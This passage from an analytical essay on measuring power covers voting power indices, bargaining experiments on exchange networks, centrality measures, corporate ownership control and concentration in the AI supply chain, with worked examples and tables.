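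The main defence of the indices is that they are meant to measure the power that voting rules give each voter. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, accept that an index does not measure the current power of known voters on known issues. They compare equal a priori power to equality before the law, which does not guarantee that people will do equally well. From 1995, the four largest EU members had ten votes each. This gave them equal power under the rules but not equal influence, since some had more skilful diplomats or more allies. Governments and their alliances change, so the designers of a constitution should ignore current preferences. A priori power also provides a baseline for measuring how much those preferences matter.

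Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, reply that treating all future situations as equally likely makes the answer depend on how one divides them up. Three voters can vote yes or no in eight combinations, so if all eight are equally likely, the chance of a unanimous yes is 1/8. If every total from zero to three yes votes is equally likely, the chance is 1/4. Felsenthal and Machover defend treating the eight combinations as equally likely because they cannot be divided further. This is a reasonable convention for judging a rule, but the Pirate Party's records show how badly it can predict behaviour.

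Before anyone delegates, each member of the Pirate Party has one vote and the same a priori power, so all the inequality comes from members' choices. Kling and colleagues treated the weights after delegation as given, which makes sense for finding out who could decide a particular vote. To decide whether to limit delegations, the party would instead need to predict how members would delegate under each rule.

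Felsenthal and Machover's answer on procedure is that several voting bodies can be combined into one larger simple game. The combined game can show whose consent a proposal needs, but it leaves out the advantage of writing the proposal.

### How far the outcome would move

The economists Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén include both preferences and procedure in their measure of power. In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2003), they compare the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome", the one that would have followed if an actor had behaved differently or wanted something different. The size of the difference is the actor's power in that particular case. Averaging it over the situations that might arise gives the actor's power in advance.

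Suppose a committee of three sets a budget by majority vote. Ana wants to spend 20, Ben 50 and Carl 80, so the committee chooses 50.

- If Ben wanted 51, the budget would be 51. It moves by as much as his preference does, so his power is 1.
- If Ana wanted 21, the budget would still be 50, so her power is 0.
- If Ana wanted 60, she would become the middle voter and the budget would rise to 60.

The last case shows that the analyst has to decide how large a change to consider. With small changes, only the middle voter has power. Averaging over equally likely orderings of the three ideals then gives each member 1/3, which is again the Shapley-Shubik index.

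Napel and Widgrén include procedure by adding a proposer, who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer on a scale from 0 to 1. Four of five voters must accept it, or the policy stays at 0. A voter whose ideal is 0.3 will accept anything up to 0.6, because 0 and 0.6 are equally far from 0.3. The proposer can lose one vote, so the voter with the second-lowest ideal limits how high the offer can be.

Suppose this voter's ideal is 0.3 and the proposer's is 0.8. The proposer offers 0.6. If the voter's ideal rose by 0.01, the offer would rise by 0.02, so the voter's power is 2 and the proposer's is 0. If the voter's ideal were 0.5 instead, the proposer could get 0.8, and a small change in the proposer's ideal would change the outcome by the same amount, so the proposer's power would be 1 and the voter's 0. When every ideal is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the proposer's average power is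 0.625 and each voter's is 0.15.

The older indices are special cases of this approach. If the only outcomes are pass and fail, changing a vote moves the outcome by one or not at all, and averaging over random votes gives the Banzhaf measure or, with different probabilities, the Shapley-Shubik index. The potential power of the Pirate Party's delegates is the same kind of comparison for a particular vote. The approach therefore resolves the objection about agenda-setting and still allows constitutional analysis. But the analyst must model the procedure and choose a distribution of preferences, and the result can depend heavily on both.

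### Correlated votes

Realistic probabilities create another difficulty when votes are correlated. Machover (2007), in *Discussion topic*, gives an example from George Wilmers. Five people decide by simple majority, but their opinions are so closely linked that exactly two or exactly three yes votes never occur. The other twelve voting patterns are equally likely. A voter is critical only when the other four split evenly, which would make the total two or three. Nobody is ever critical, so everyone's power is zero even though the five decide everything, a conclusion Machover calls absurd.

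People can get their way without having any power, so measuring how often they do is no solution. Bernard Steunenberg and two colleagues proposed scoring actors by how close outcomes come to their ideals, and Felsenthal and Machover welcomed the idea. Napel and Widgrén object with an example. A boy leads a group of friends and proposes what they do each afternoon, and his little brother joins in without having a say. Because the brothers have similar tastes, the younger one scores higher than the friends who vote.

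Beisbart (2008), in *Groups Can Make a Difference*, instead looks for the smallest group that includes a given voter and could reverse the result by changing its votes. In Wilmers' example, if only Ben votes yes, Ana needs one other person to switch to yes with her. If only Ana votes yes, or nobody does, the smallest such group including her has three members. The same holds in reverse when four or five people vote yes. Ana therefore scores 0 for groups of one, 2/3 for groups of two and 1/3 for groups of three.

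These scores measure how close each voter is to making a difference, but a voter can score highly just because someone else in the group is powerful. Under a dictatorship, a powerless voter and the dictator can always reverse the result together, so the powerless voter scores 1 for groups of two. Each voter's scores for different group sizes always add up to 1, so they have to be kept separate to show differences between voters.

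Voting power also depends on why votes are correlated. Suppose five people always vote the same way. If they do so because they all read the same newspaper, none of them could change the result alone. If four of them copy Ana, she decides every result, although she is never critical when the others' votes are held fixed. The voting record would be the same in both cases. Bovens and Beisbart (2007) proposed a measure that uses information about such causes, but as Beisbart points out, this information is often very hard to obtain.

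## Bargaining experiments on small networks

In a market, people's power depends partly on who else they and their partners could deal with. In 1983, the sociologists Karen Cook, Richard Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi tested this by having people bargain over points in a small network, and found that the person in the centre did not do best.

### Five people in a line

Five participants, here called Ana, Ben, Carl, Dana and Ed, were connected in a line in that order. Neighbours could divide 24 points between them, and each person could make only one deal per round. Ana and Ed, at the two ends, could also deal with each other, but for only 8 points. People exchanged offers until they agreed or ran out of time, and a pair that failed to agree got nothing. The researchers hid each participant's earnings from the others to limit the influence of ideas about fairness. In their review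 of such experiments, *Social Exchange Networks*, Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016) describe this design as the standard for many later ones.

Ben and Dana did best. *Power and Centrality* (Bonacich, 1987) reports that they kept an average of 15.43 points in deals with Ana or Ed and 13.97 in deals with Carl. That left Carl with about 10 points per deal, and Ana and Ed with about 8.6.

Five people can make at most two deals worth 24 points, so someone always misses out. There are three ways to make two such deals:

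- Ana with Ben and Carl with Dana, which leaves out Ed
- Ana with Ben and Dana with Ed, which leaves out Carl
- Ben with Carl and Dana with Ed, which leaves out Ana

A person's position is strong when their partners have no good alternatives. Ben and Dana always have a partner, and whoever misses out has a reason to offer one of them more in the next round. Carl has as many partners as Ben does, but his position is weaker because Ben and Dana can each turn to someone at the end of the line who has no other good option.

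An experiment in *Responses to Social Exchange and Social Exclusion in Networks* (1997) helps explain how this advantage leads to more points. After being left out of a deal, people lowered their demands by more than they raised them after making one.

Cook and colleagues also simulated bargaining on this network and on larger ones with 7, 10 and 13 people. In every case, the people one step in from the edge gained more per deal than the person in the centre.

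### Four standard measures of centrality

The result was surprising because earlier experiments had found that when a group can communicate only along fixed links, the most central person usually becomes the leader. Researchers commonly use four measures of centrality. In the formulas, aᵢⱼ is the adjacency matrix entry for nodes i and j, here 1 if they are linked and 0 if not.

- **Degree** is the number of links a node has: Σⱼ aᵢⱼ.
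- **Closeness** is one divided by the sum of a node's distances to all other nodes, counted in links: 1 / Σⱼ d(i, j).
- **Betweenness** adds up, over all pairs of other nodes, the share of the shortest paths between them that pass through the node: Σ gⱼₖ(i) / gⱼₖ, where gⱼₖ is the number of shortest paths between j and k, and gⱼₖ(i) is the number of those that include i.
- **Eigenvector centrality** makes each node's score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores: xᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix (about 1.73 for the line of five).

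| Measure | Ana and Ed | Ben and Dana | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Closeness | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Eigenvector centrality (Carl = 1) | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Points per deal in the experiment | 8.6 | 14.0 or 15.4 | 10.0 |

Carl ties for first place on degree and leads on the other three measures. Abeltino and colleagues associate degree with access to others, betweenness with brokerage and closeness with efficiency. These are advantages for someone who passes on news. But Carl could not broker anything in this experiment, because Ben and Dana could not make a deal even with Carl's help.

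### A score that can fall when neighbours are strong

Bonacich had proposed eigenvector centrality in 1972. The 1987 article generalises it so that well-connected neighbours can either raise or lower a node's score:

cᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (α + β cⱼ)

The constant α only sets the scale. The parameter β determines how much the neighbours' scores matter, and in which direction. With α = 1, and with Dana and Ed scoring the same as Ben and Ana by symmetry, the line of five gives three equations:

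Ana = 1 + β × Ben

Ben = 2 + β × (Ana + Carl)

Carl = 2 + 2β × Ben

| β | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dana | Ed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.46 | 6.15 | 6.92 | 6.15 | 3.46 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.4 | 0.38 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.38 |

When β is zero, the score is just the degree. For β between about −0.58 and 0.58, Carl has the highest score when β is positive, and Ben and Dana do when it is negative. These limits are plus and minus one divided by the largest eigenvalue. Beyond them, the effects of increasingly distant links no longer add up to a finite total.

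A positive β can represent the probability that a person passes on a message. A person's score is then the expected number of messages they cause, directly or indirectly. The same applies to orders in a hierarchy. Suppose a president has one direct subordinate, who manages two other people. The president scores 1 + 2β and the subordinate scores 2, so the president scores higher only if the subordinate passes on more than half of the president's orders.

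If β is negative, strong neighbours reduce a person's score. When β is −0.4, Ben's neighbours score only 0.38 and 0.77, while both of Carl's score 1.54. This matches the experiment. The measure also ranks Carl above Ana, as the points per deal do, although Cook and colleagues had expected the two positions to be equally weak. Bonacich counts this as evidence for the measure.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the order of Carl and Ana depends on the exact value of β. At −0.5 they both score zero. At −0.55 Ana scores −1.1 and Carl −2.2, which puts Carl last. Yet in a later exchange with the management researcher Simon Rodan (*Comment & Response on Choosing the 'β' Parameter*), Bonacich recommends the negative extreme of β for bargaining networks. RDocumentation, a website with manuals for the statistical language R, warns that the scores are unstable as β changes, particularly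 when it is negative, and advises users to have a theoretical reason for their choice.

The measure also fails on the seven-person network, where a central person can deal with three others, each of whom has one further possible partner. The scores are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 from the centre outwards for every permitted value of β, so the centre always leads. But in the simulation, the three people in between kept 15.21 of the 24 points when they dealt with the centre. Bonacich gets the right order only by counting the outer people towards their neighbours' scores but not the neighbours towards theirs, and admits that this is ad hoc. Asking who might be left without a partner gives the right answer. If the seven people make three deals, the three in between always have partners, and either the centre or one of the outer people has none.

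### Why the network cannot supply the sign of β

The line of five is the same graph whether its links carry news or bargains. If Carl hears news from Ben, he can still hear more from Dana, so well-informed neighbours are useful. If Carl makes a deal with Ben, neither can deal with anyone else in that round, so neighbours with other options are a disadvantage. β is therefore positive for news and negative for bargains, and the researcher has to know what the links mean to choose the sign. Anyone who ranks companies by centrality, including AI companies, has to make the same choice.

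β can be positive even when the members of a network compete. American college football teams compete, but a team rises in the polls by playing highly ranked opponents, so Bonacich thinks a positive β is right for them.

Data cannot always settle the question either. For three people in a line, with α = 1, the scores are 4, 6 and 4 if β is 0.5, and 0, 2 and 0 if β is −0.5. The second set is the first with four subtracted from each score, so both correlate equally well with any other measure of power. As Rodan points out, a researcher who assumed that strong neighbours are harmful and one who assumed the opposite would both find support in such a network.

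The rules of exchange can matter as much as the links. In *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks* (Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues, 2010), 36 people bargained at the same time. Each linked pair had a minute to agree on how to divide two dollars. In a preliminary session, people could make a deal with every partner, and they split the money equally in 82 per cent of deals. In the main session, the researchers limited how many deals each person could make. Only a third of the 1,271 deals were equal, and the average split was about 60 to 40.

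One of the networks was a grid in which everyone had four partners. Half the people could make one deal and the other half could make three. When members of the two groups dealt with each other, those limited to one deal took 57 per cent of the money. They needed only one of their four partners, while the others needed three. Every position had the same pattern of links, so any centrality score computed from the links alone would have been the same for everyone.

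The form of exchange may matter too. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compares people who negotiate binding terms with people who do each other favours without knowing whether they will be returned. The researchers predicted that people would use their advantages less when exchanging favours, and their experiment partly supported this.

### Predicting how people divide the points

Bonacich's measure ranks positions, but several later theories also predict how many points each person will get. A line of four people with 24 points to split on each link shows how these theories differ. All four can make a deal if each inner person deals with the outer person next to them, but if the two inner people deal with each other, the outer people have no one left to deal with.

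Four of these theories lead to the same formula for a deal between an inner and an outer person:

inner person's points = ½ × (24 + inner person's fallback − outer person's fallback)

A fallback is what someone could expect without this deal. Each person gets their fallback plus half of what remains after subtracting both fallbacks from the total, which is the mathematician John Nash's solution to two-person bargaining. The theories differ on what each person's fallback is.

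Equi-dependence theory, which Cook and Yamagishi proposed in 1992, uses the best offer a person could get elsewhere as the fallback. *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* (2026) traces the same idea to a 1984 article by Rochford and calls the result a balanced outcome. On the line of four, the inner people get 16 points each and the outer people get 8 each. To deal with the other inner person, an inner person would have to match those 16 points and keep only 8. The inner person's fallback is therefore 8 and the outer person's is 0, so the formula gives the inner person 16, which matches the split.

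GPI-R ("graph-theoretic power index" with "resistance"), a model from 1995, instead sets a person's fallback at half the points times their chance of making a deal if everyone seeks partners at random. The two inner people seek each other one time in four, so an outer person's chance is 0.75 and their fallback is 9. The inner people always find a partner, so their fallback is 12. A variant, GPI-RD, also multiplies each fallback by the person's share of the pair's links, on the theory that people expect someone with many links to bargain harder. Another variant squares the chance of making a deal.

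Emanuelson (2005), in *Improving the Precision and Parsimony of Network Exchange Theory*, tested the three GPI models on eight networks, with students who took turns in every position. On the line of four, the inner people kept an average of 13.58 points in deals with an outer person. The last column below gives the average gap between prediction and result over the study's twelve kinds of deal, with an equal split for comparison.

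| Theory | Inner fallback | Outer fallback | Predicted points for inner person | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | – | – | 12 | 1.60 |
| GPI-R | 12 | 9 | 13.5 | 0.45 |
| GPI-RD | 8 | 3 | 14.5 | 1.09 |
| GPI-R with squared chances | 12 | 6.75 | 14.6 | 1.18 |
| Equi-dependence | 8 | 0 | 16 | not tested |

The simplest GPI model predicted best. Neuhofer and colleagues report that it also ranked first, and equi-dependence ninth, when David Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008. Willer had helped to develop GPI-R, so a test by another group would be more convincing. But an earlier study by its developers had favoured GPI-RD, and Emanuelson's larger dataset went against that result.

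GPI-R covers only networks where differences in power are fairly small, which excludes the line of five. Calculating the chances requires considering every possible sequence of deals, and Emanuelson notes that the available programs could handle at most about 15 people.

*Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* (2009) states that balanced outcomes match experimental data quite well. This seems too generous. On the line of five, the theory predicts that Ben and Dana will get practically all of the 24 points, but they averaged about 14 or 15. In the networks of 36 people where everyone could make one deal, it predicted at least 30 deals in which one person would take nearly everything. Chakraborty and colleagues found only ten in which anyone got more than 90 per cent.

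Their results do support the general pattern behind a negative β. In those networks, people with more partners got a larger share of each deal (a correlation of 0.59), and people whose partners had more partners got a smaller one (−0.60). The researchers also compared two groups of three people. Each person had six partners, and each of those partners had seven. In one group, the partners' other contacts were mostly people with nobody else to deal with, and its members averaged 35 per cent of a deal. In the other group, those contacts had plenty of options, and the average was 57 per cent. Braun and Gautschi's 2006 theory cannot explain this difference, because it uses only a person's own links and those of their partners.

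Part of the variation was unrelated to position. The computer randomly assigned people to new positions for each game, and those who typically took longer to close a deal got larger shares (a correlation of 0.67). Position also matters less when weak participants can combine. In a 1984 experiment that Neuhofer and colleagues describe, Cook and Gillmore let two weak people form a coalition against a stronger one. Coalitions were more common when the power imbalance was greater, and the coalitions split the profits almost equally with the stronger person.

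## Corporate ownership and the AI supply chain as networks

A shareholder can control a company without owning any of its shares directly, by controlling other companies that own them. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, traced such chains around the world. They started with 43,060 transnational companies in a 2007 business database, and followed the recorded shareholdings up to the owners and down to the subsidiaries. The resulting network has about 600,000 people and companies and a million links. Each link points from an owner to a company and is weighted by the percentage owned. They calculated that 737 owners held 80 per cent of the control over the transnational companies' revenue.

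### Control along a chain of companies

Suppose Ana owns 51 per cent of company X, X owns 51 per cent of Y, and Y owns 51 per cent of Z, with small shareholders owning the rest of each. Ana's indirect stake in Z is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13 per cent. But she has full control of Z, because she can outvote everyone else at X and so decides how X votes at Y, and therefore how Y votes at Z.

Vitali and colleagues use the term network control for the total revenue that an owner can influence in this way:

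cᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ (vⱼ + cⱼ)

Here vⱼ is company j's own revenue, cⱼ is the revenue that j controls through its shareholdings, and Cᵢⱼ is i's direct control over j, from 0 to 1. As in Bonacich's centrality with a positive β, links to powerful actors raise the score.

Company records show who owns the shares, but Cᵢⱼ has to come from a model. Vitali and colleagues tried three:

- **Linear:** control equals the percentage owned.
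- **Threshold:** an owner with more than half the shares has full control, and the others have none.
- **Relative:** each owner's control is their squared stake divided by the sum of all the squared stakes, which favours an owner whose stake is much larger than anyone else's.

The table shows the results of these models for Ana's chain, where each company has revenue of 100 million and the small shareholders own 1 per cent each. It also shows them for a single company in which Ben owns 20 per cent and 80 other people own 1 per cent each. For comparison, it includes the two main voting power indices, calculated by assuming that each shareholders' meeting decides by simple majority.

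| Model | Ana's network control | Ben's control of his company |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90 million | 20% |
| Threshold | 300 million | 0% |
| Relative | 289 million | 83% |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 300 million | 25% |
| Banzhaf measure | 300 million | 97% |

Ana has nearly full control under every model except the linear one, but Ben's score ranges from zero to nearly full control depending on the model. The choice of model therefore matters most for companies with one large minority shareholder and many small ones.

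The linear formula for network control overstates control when companies own each other. If two companies with revenue of 1 each own 90 per cent of the other, the formula gives each of them control over revenue of 9, although their combined revenue is only 2, because it counts the same revenue repeatedly. Vitali and colleagues correct this by ignoring any links back to the company they are scoring, which reduces its network control to 0.9.

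They also correct the control score of an outsider with a small stake in a group of companies that own the rest of one another. The uncorrected formula credits the outsider with control of the whole group. In an example with six actors of equal value, the correction reduces the outsider's control from 5 to 0.5. The higher figure makes sense for profits, which must eventually reach the only owner outside the group, but it overstates control because the companies in the group can outvote the outsider.

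### The 737 largest holders

Wal-Mart had the highest revenue of any company in the data but no network control, because it owned no shares in other transnational companies. Walton Enterprises, the founding family's holding company, ranked fifteenth for control. Barclays ranked first, with about 4 per cent of total control, and most of the others near the top were banks, insurers and fund managers. Many of them belonged to a core of about 1,300 companies that all owned shares in one another, directly or indirectly. Within this core, 147 companies held nearly 40 per cent of total control, and Vitali and colleagues called them an economic "super-entity".

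The 737 largest holders made up 0.61 per cent of the actors in the ranking. Revenue was less concentrated, with the top 4.35 per cent of actors accounting for 80 per cent of it.

Abeltino and colleagues object that a majority threshold gives minority shareholders no influence, even when they are decisive. But the number of owners needed to reach 80 per cent of control is similar in all three models: 737 with the threshold model, 763 with the linear model and 648 with the relative model. The choice of model therefore makes little difference to the overall level of concentration, though it can make a large difference to a particular owner's score, as it does to Ben's.

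Another objection is that fund managers buy shares for their returns and do not try to run companies. Vitali and colleagues cite mixed evidence. One study found that Fidelity's fund voted against company management only 33 per cent of the time, but the average for 11 other funds was above 60 per cent. Funds can also press managers in private, for example to cut jobs. Vitali and colleagues conclude that the top holders are at least in a position to exert considerable control. This is enough for a measure of capacity, but it does not show how much of that capacity the holders use. Exercised power can be much smaller than potential power, as in Germany's Pirate Party, where it was on average only about a third as large.

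The term "super-entity" also suggests that the 147 companies act together. Vitali and colleagues acknowledge that no study had shown whether the companies had ever done so. They think it is plausible, because even small groups of companies with shares in one another have affected competition in national airline, car and steel markets.

The measured concentration of control depends heavily on this assumption. The list of the 50 largest holders implies a Herfindahl-Hirschman index for control below 0.01, which is lower than the index for a hundred equal holders. If the 147 companies acted as one, their combined share would raise the index to about 0.15. The study therefore shows extreme inequality among a very large number of owners, but it does not show that any owner or group of owners dominates the rest. The ranking is also out of date, since it lists Lehman Brothers, which collapsed in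 2008, in 34th place.

### Voting power when companies own each other

Network control counts the same revenue several times. In Ana's chain, X scores 200 million and Y scores 100 million, although Ana decides what both of them do. The Karos-Peters index, published in 2015, separates controlling others from being controlled.

As Abeltino and colleagues explain, the index starts from a list of the actors that each group S can control, either directly or through companies it already controls. This defines a simple game for each actor k, in which S wins if it can control k. The index adds up actor i's Shapley-Shubik scores over all these games, then subtracts 1 if others can control i:

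Φᵢ = Σₖ φᵢ(vₖ) − vᵢ(N)

N is the group of all actors, so vᵢ(N) is 1 for a company that others can control and 0 for a person such as Ana. Abeltino and colleagues print the subtraction inside the sum, probably by mistake, since this would repeat the subtraction for every k.

In the chain, only Ana can control X, so she scores 1 in that game. Either Ana or X can control Y, so each scores 1/2. Ana, X and Y can each control Z, so each scores 1/3.

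| Actor | Network control (threshold model) | Karos-Peters index |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 300 million | 1.83 |
| X | 200 million | −0.17 |
| Y | 100 million | −0.67 |
| Z | 0 | −1 |

The Karos-Peters scores always add up to zero, and a negative score means that a company is more controlled than controlling.

The index also handles cross-holdings. Suppose Ana owns 40 per cent of X, Ben owns 30 per cent and Y owns 30 per cent, while X owns all of Y. X can then use Y's votes at its own shareholders' meeting. Ana and Ben can control X together, or either can control it with the help of X or Y. In the game for control of X, Ana and Ben score 1/3 each, and X and Y score 1/6 each. In the game for control of Y, X scores 1/2 and the others score 1/6 each. After the subtractions, Ana and Ben have 1/2 each, X has −1/3 and Y has −2/3. Ana's larger stake gives her no advantage over Ben, because each needs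 exactly one ally.

Abeltino and colleagues report a criticism by Mizuno and co-authors that the index often just reproduces the initial distribution of shares. The index also gives every company the same weight, so control of a small shop counts as much as control of a bank.

Checking every possible group of shareholders is impossible in a network of thousands of companies, so the Network Power Index uses random simulations. Each round puts a company's shareholders in random order and adds up their votes until they reach a majority. The shareholder who completes the majority controls the company in that round, along with whatever the company controls further down the chain. Ben would control his company in about a quarter of the rounds. An owner's score is the average over many rounds.

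This method assigns little control to intermediaries such as asset managers. *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) describes a later version, Network Power Flow, that also records the control passing through each intermediary. Researchers have not settled how much an indirect holding should count compared with a direct one, according to *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021).

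### A map of the AI industry

AI companies depend on one another for chips, data, computing capacity and money, often without owning shares in each other. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records these relationships from public documents. One example is Meta's purchase of 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI in 2025. A model of control with a 50 per cent threshold would ignore this stake.

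The researchers began with 36 developers of AI models, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. For every month from November 2022 to October 2026, a program searched Google for each developer's name alongside words such as "partnership" and "investment". A language model then read the pages and listed the relationships they described, with the type and direction of each. It found about 9,700 actors in more than 13,000 documents, and 4,520 of these actors appeared at least three times. The network counts each type of relationship between two actors at most once a month.

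Cen and colleagues tried to check 50 relationships by hand. They confirmed every detail they checked for 45 and found one with the wrong status. They could not check the other four, in some cases because the page no longer existed.

### Five rankings of the same companies

Cen and colleagues ranked the actors by degree, betweenness and three measures that use the direction of links. In their network, a link normally points from a supplier or investor to the company it supplies or invests in.

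**Two-hop descendants** are the actors that a company supplies directly, plus the actors that those actors supply.

**PageRank**, originally a method for ranking web pages, gives a node a high score when nodes with high scores link to it. Each node divides its own score equally among the nodes it links to:

PRᵢ = (1 − α) + α Σⱼ PRⱼ / Outⱼ

The sum covers every node j that links to i, and Outⱼ is the number of links that leave j. The constant α is usually 0.85, which makes influence fade along long paths.

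**SpringRank** scores how far upstream an actor is. It treats each link as a spring that tries to hold the supplier exactly one unit above the customer, and finds the heights that strain the springs least. In symbols, it chooses the scores s to minimise

Σ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ − 1)²

where Aᵢⱼ is the number of links from i to j. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set their average to zero.

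Suppose a chip factory supplies a chip designer, which supplies an AI developer. The measures disagree even about this network:

| Company | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Two-hop descendants | SpringRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 2 | 1 |
| Chip designer | 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 1 | 0 |
| AI developer | 1 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | −1 |

The company in the middle scores highest on degree and betweenness, the final customer on PageRank, and the first supplier on the other two measures. If the developer also supplied the factory, all three companies would have a SpringRank of 0, because none would be further upstream than the others.

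The real rankings show a similar pattern. The next table covers supply, investment, ownership, partnerships and a few other kinds of relationship.

| Company | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Two-hop descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 0.163 | 0.0436 | 1,773 |
| NVIDIA | 1,163 | 0.120 | 0.0437 | 1,817 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.115 | 0.0339 | 1,737 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.086 | 0.0508 | 1,569 |
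| Anthropic | 771 | 0.071 | 0.0409 | 1,598 |

Google leads on degree and betweenness, OpenAI on PageRank, and NVIDIA on two-hop descendants. NVIDIA loses this lead when Cen and colleagues count only supply relationships, with 1,017 descendants to Google's 1,019 and Amazon's 1,018.

OpenAI may rank first more because it depends on powerful suppliers than because other companies depend on it. If the researchers ran PageRank in the direction of their links, from supplier to customer, it gives companies higher scores for what they receive. The results suggest that it does, because among supply relationships NVIDIA has the fourth-highest degree but only the eighth-highest PageRank, behind Hugging Face and Snowflake. Reversing every link before the calculation would give suppliers higher scores instead. The choice of direction, like the sign of Bonacich's β, has to depend on what the links mean.

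Cen and colleagues calculated SpringRank scores using only supply relationships and actors with at least 50 links. The chip manufacturer TSMC had the highest score, 1.60, followed by the chip company Groq with 1.41 and the data-centre company Crusoe with 1.25. The United States government had the lowest score, −0.79, because it mostly buys.

A supplier can have a high SpringRank even if its customers could replace it. GMI Cloud and IREN, which rent out computing capacity, score higher than the chip company Broadcom, although customers can rent capacity from many other companies. ASML makes machines that TSMC uses to print chips, so it should be upstream of TSMC. It is missing from the six highest scores, probably because too few of the documents mention it.

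### Concentration of reported relationships

Cen and colleagues also measured concentration among companies. A company's share is its number of relationships, counted by month, divided by the total for all companies. The last column of the table, 1 divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), is the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same HHI.

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini coefficient | HHI | 1/HHI |
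|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3,677 | 0.835 | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 0.012 | 83.1 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 0.054 | 18.4 |

Computing and hardware is the most concentrated part on both statistics. These values are not comparable with those that competition authorities calculate from sales, because every relationship has two ends. Even a company that took part in every relationship would account for only half the ends, and the index would be little more than 0.25.

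The choice of 36 starting companies also affects the result. Cen and colleagues take the value of 27.6 for models, which is below 36, as evidence of both concentration and good coverage. The evidence for good coverage is weak, because searching for 36 names will produce a network dominated by those names whether or not other companies matter.

The study reports that concentration rose between December 2022 and June 2026, with upward trends in the Gini coefficient, the share of the top 10 per cent of companies, and 1/HHI. But a rise in 1/HHI means that the HHI fell, which is a sign of lower concentration. This may be an error in the text, although all three trends could also be real. For example, if a market changes from two companies with 45 per cent each and ten with 1 per cent each to four with 22.5 per cent each and a hundred with 0.1 per cent each, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.73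 to 0.86 because there are many more small companies, while the HHI falls from 0.41 to 0.20 because there are more large ones. Until someone resolves the inconsistency, only the Gini coefficient and the top 10 per cent's share support the claim that concentration rose.

A more basic problem is that the links count reported relationships, not dependence or money. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI appears in all 48 months and so counts 48 times, while a vital contract that the press reported once counts once. The size of a deal makes no difference. In February 2026, one article described a letter of intent for NVIDIA to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and another said NVIDIA was close to investing about $20 billion. Both support the same link. Secret contracts are missing, and more than a third of the relationships come from two outlets, Yahoo Finance and TechCrunch. The rankings are therefore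 best read as a guide to which companies are prominent in public reports of AI deals.

### Suppliers without substitutes

A chokepoint is a stage of production that depends on one or very few suppliers. To find chokepoints, Cen and colleagues group closely linked actors into clusters and count each actor's partners in other clusters. In computing and hardware, NVIDIA has 165 such partners, AMD has 48 and TSMC has 27. ASML is not in the top ten, although it is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. A supplier with few customers can be indispensable to all of them. Similarly, people in the bargaining experiments gained more from their partners' lack of alternatives than from a central position.

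Akimitsu (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) calculates concentration separately for each stage of AI production. The table converts the results to a scale from 0 to 1, on which US authorities consider a market above 0.18 highly concentrated.

| Stage | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of advanced AI models | 19% (one company) | 0.11 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 0.14 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one company) | 0.42 |
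| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 0.81 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 0.98 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 1.00 |

The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, so it leaves out people who use a developer's own products. It differs so much from the figures for the later stages that a better figure might not change the overall pattern.

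Market shares show a chokepoint only if the analyst defines the market to include just the products that customers can substitute for one another. Five companies supply 70 per cent of all chip-making equipment, which is consistent with an HHI as low as 0.10. That market includes lithography machines, but a factory cannot replace one with a machine that does a different job. Akimitsu treats lithography as a separate market, so the index for that step is 1.

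Spending on an input can also understate its supplier's power. When the price of an input rises slightly, the cost of the product rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip, a 10 per cent rise in its price would add only 0.01 per cent. But a factory that needs gallium cannot make chips without it. China used this power when it required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

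A simple game can account for substitutes. Suppose an AI chip requires lithography from ASML, packaging from TSMC and memory from any one of three manufacturers, and a group of suppliers wins if it can produce the chip. The Shapley-Shubik index gives ASML and TSMC 45 per cent each and each memory manufacturer about 3 per cent. These scores are a much better guide than a count of deals to which suppliers can stop production. However, the calculation assumes that any one memory manufacturer could meet all the demand. The largest has about 57 per cent of the market, so if it stopped supplying, the other two would have to more than double their output.

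How long a chokepoint lasts depends on how quickly others can build an alternative. Gallium is a by-product of processing other ores, mainly aluminium ore. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing supplies of these ores could yield five times the present output of gallium. China's share of production is therefore a good measure of its power this year, but could overstate it once refineries elsewhere install equipment to recover gallium.

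## Which parts of a network can steer the whole

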